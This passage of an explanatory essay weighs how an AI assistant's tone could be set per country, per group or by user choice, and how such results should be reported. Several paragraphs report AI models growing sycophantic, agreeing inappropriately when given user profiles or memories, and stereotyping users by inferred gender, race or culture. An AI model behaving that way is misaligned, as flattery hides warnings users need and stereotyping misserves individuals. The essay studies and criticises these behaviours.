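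National rankings also hide minority preferences. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite out of four. If a company can offer only one assistant everywhere, it also needs a way to choose a tone from three separate results.

### Giving each group a different tone

If the assistant is warm in country A and terse in B and C, 61% of people get the tone they prefer (0.20 × 70 + 0.50 × 55 + 0.30 × 65). The best single tone suits 53%, so country-specific tones help, but 39% of people still don't get the tone they prefer.

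People also belong to many groups at once. A 60-year-old French woman is French, female and over 55, and these groups may favour different tones. Training a separate model for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 models, most with very few ratings to learn from.

In October 2026, Brodkey and Tamez, with Aaron Roth, published a method that avoids this. The researchers name the groups in advance, and for each group the method keeps a set of probabilities for how often to give each response. For the woman in Lyon, it combines the probabilities for her three groups. After she compares two responses, it makes the response she preferred more likely in all three, and gives more weight to whichever group's probabilities would have done better than the combination. The final system averages the combinations used during training.

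With enough comparisons, the method guarantees that distortion within each named group stays within the same limit that the best single rule achieves for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, that group's distortion approaches 1. Adding groups requires few extra comparisons, but small groups require more than large ones. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of users needs ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

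The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each training participant's ratings into a single vote between two coffees, then used the ratings of people left out of the training to check how well the results suited six overlapping groups, such as women, people aged 45 and over, and people who knew little about coffee. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mix of coffees. This means the worst-served group got about 93% of the benefit of its own best mix, instead of 78%.

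However, handing out the coffees at random scored 1.12, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the harm that the single learned mix did to some groups. The researchers also looked at the data before choosing the groups and deliberately included some with unusual tastes, so other groups might benefit less.

They ran a similar test with six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, and distortion in the worst-served group fell from 1.36 to 1.07. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the ratings by playing sixteen kinds of people. For some groups, the researchers had told the model to prefer direct or expressive writing, which made those groups' tastes unusually easy to predict. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for real people's preferences about the tone of AI responses.

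### Objections to adapting by group

A tone that suits a country's majority can annoy everyone else there. In country B, 45% of people would get terse feedback although they prefer warm. They would also get terse feedback if the assistant used that tone in every country, but they might resent it more if they learned that the assistant had chosen it because of where they live. This problem is common because people within a country disagree widely, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found they do about values.

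Adaptation can also turn into stereotyping. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI models to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey using profiles of 1,000 real respondents, which included their age, education, occupation and continent. The profiles brought five of the models' answers closer to the respondents' own. But in 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the average for a person's group than the person's own answers were. When the researchers compared people with others in the same group, the figure was about 50%.

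This result is less damning than it sounds, because the group's average is usually the safest guess about a stranger when only their age and occupation are known. The researchers also replaced the profiles with simulated conversations. GPT-5.1 then relied less on the stereotype, and its figure fell to 32.4%, but its answers matched the respondents' less well than when it knew nothing about them, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.57 instead of 0.58. The danger is that an assistant will treat its first guess as fact and ignore what the user says later.

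It may also guess the wrong group. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran 14,000 simulated conversations with three small models, in which users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. The models inferred users' gender and race from stereotypical cues, such as an interest in clothing design, and sometimes kept doing so after a user stated a different identity. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes research in which models also tied names to particular cultures, with especially strong biases for Korea, India and Russia.

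Adaptation can raise the average even if such mistakes are common. Suppose the assistant guesses wrongly for a share e of people in every country and gives them the other tone. The share who get the tone they prefer is then (61 − 22e)%, which beats the 53% for a single terse tone as long as e is below 36%. But real mistakes would fall mainly on immigrants, people with foreign names and people who write in a second language. They might get the wrong tone every day even if the average were high.

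The most serious objection is that an assistant that adapts its manner may also change its verdict. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to tempt an assistant into agreeing when it should correct or challenge the user. Placing a profile of the imaginary user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. An assistant might therefore be less likely to mention the missing staff costs to someone whose profile lists a preference for encouragement.

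Personalisation doesn't always have this effect. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), systems that extract and store memories about users led to more flattery than the plain chat history did. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, and that information about users did not increase it in GPT 5.1. The effect seems to depend heavily on how a system summarises and uses information about the user.

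Giving everyone the most popular tone can lead to flattery too. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, according to *SpecEval* (2025). Votes can encourage this, though how much depends on who votes and how. When users made false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points. In the Community Alignment data, the less agreeable response led by 2.3 points.

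### Letting users choose, with the same facts and warnings

Letting people choose their own tone is the simplest way to address the objections about stereotyping and mistaken guesses. Suppose the assistant is terse by default but has a setting for warmth. If 30% of people choose for themselves and the rest keep the default, 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 53 = 67% get the tone they prefer, assuming those who choose have typical tastes. That is more than the 61% from country-specific tones, and the assistant doesn't need to know where anyone lives. The setting does better than country-specific tones as long as at least 17% of people use it.

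Many people never change a setting, so the default still matters, and someone has to choose it with one of the rules above. The assistant could ask about tone in the first conversation, preferably by showing two short examples, since people may mean different things by "friendly". It could also start with a default for each country and let people change it, which would raise the share to 73%. Some adaptation by language is unavoidable. In French, for example, the assistant has to choose between "tu" and "vous".

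OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, and users and developers can override most of its guidelines within limits set by OpenAI. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information (OpenAI, 2025). The same division suits tone, so the café owner can choose how gently the assistant tells her about the staff costs, but the assistant has to tell her.

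There are good reasons to hold facts and warnings constant. The costs are missing from the plan whichever country its author lives in, and two people who submit the same plan should learn about the same problems. People also can't ask for a warning about a danger they don't know of. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences may conflict with their interests, because they are short-sighted or poorly informed, so even a freely chosen setting may harm them.

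The wording of a warning can vary between languages, but readers should understand the same risk and think it equally serious. In the study of bilingual readers, Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so a literal translation of an English warning into Japanese may be too weak. Some facts, such as tax rules, differ from place to place, but the assistant should apply the same standard of accuracy to them everywhere. A user who has read the same reminder nine times can reasonably ask for a shorter one, but the assistant should still describe new risks in full.

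To test whether its tone settings also change the content of responses, a company can submit the same flawed plan under every setting and user profile. If 98 of 100 terse responses mention the staff costs but only 90 of 100 warm ones do, some of the people who choose the warm setting are missing information they would have received under the terse one.

### What to report

Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about disagreements between individuals before deciding how to combine their preferences. HUMAINE is a useful example because it publishes uncertainty ranges for its scores and separate rankings by group and by question. Grok 3, for instance, came second for task performance but eighth for communication style. The researchers also say that they did not stratify people by gender or education.

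A report on tone preferences in several countries should include:

- Who rated the responses, how the researchers recruited them, how many came from each group, and who could not take part.
- Which languages people used, and whether the responses were translations.
- Which tasks the ratings cover. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and 10.5% were requests for personal advice, so its ranking may not apply to messages of condolence.
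- Which responses people could choose from, how the researchers checked their accuracy, and how they counted ties. Near-copies need a mention too, since Halpern and colleagues explain that adding them can change the scores of other responses.
- Which weights the researchers used, whom those weights represent, and whether they chose them before seeing the results.
- The result for each group, with its margin of error and the size of the minority.
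- How the ranking changes under other weights and rules, and after style adjustment.
- For an assistant that adapts its tone, how it decides which tone to use, how often it gets this wrong and for whom, and whether the facts and warnings stay the same.

A short summary of the invented café study could read: "We asked 1,000 people to compare two equally accurate responses to one business plan. The warm response won 70% of the votes in country A (margin of error 4 points), 45% in B (7 points) and 35% in C (7 points). We weighted countries by population because the assistant will be available to everyone in them. With those weights, the terse response leads with 53%, but the margin of error is 4 points, so we can't say which tone most people prefer. Pooling the votes or protecting the worst-served country would have favoured the warm response, and counting countries equally would have produced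 a tie. We recommend letting users choose the tone."
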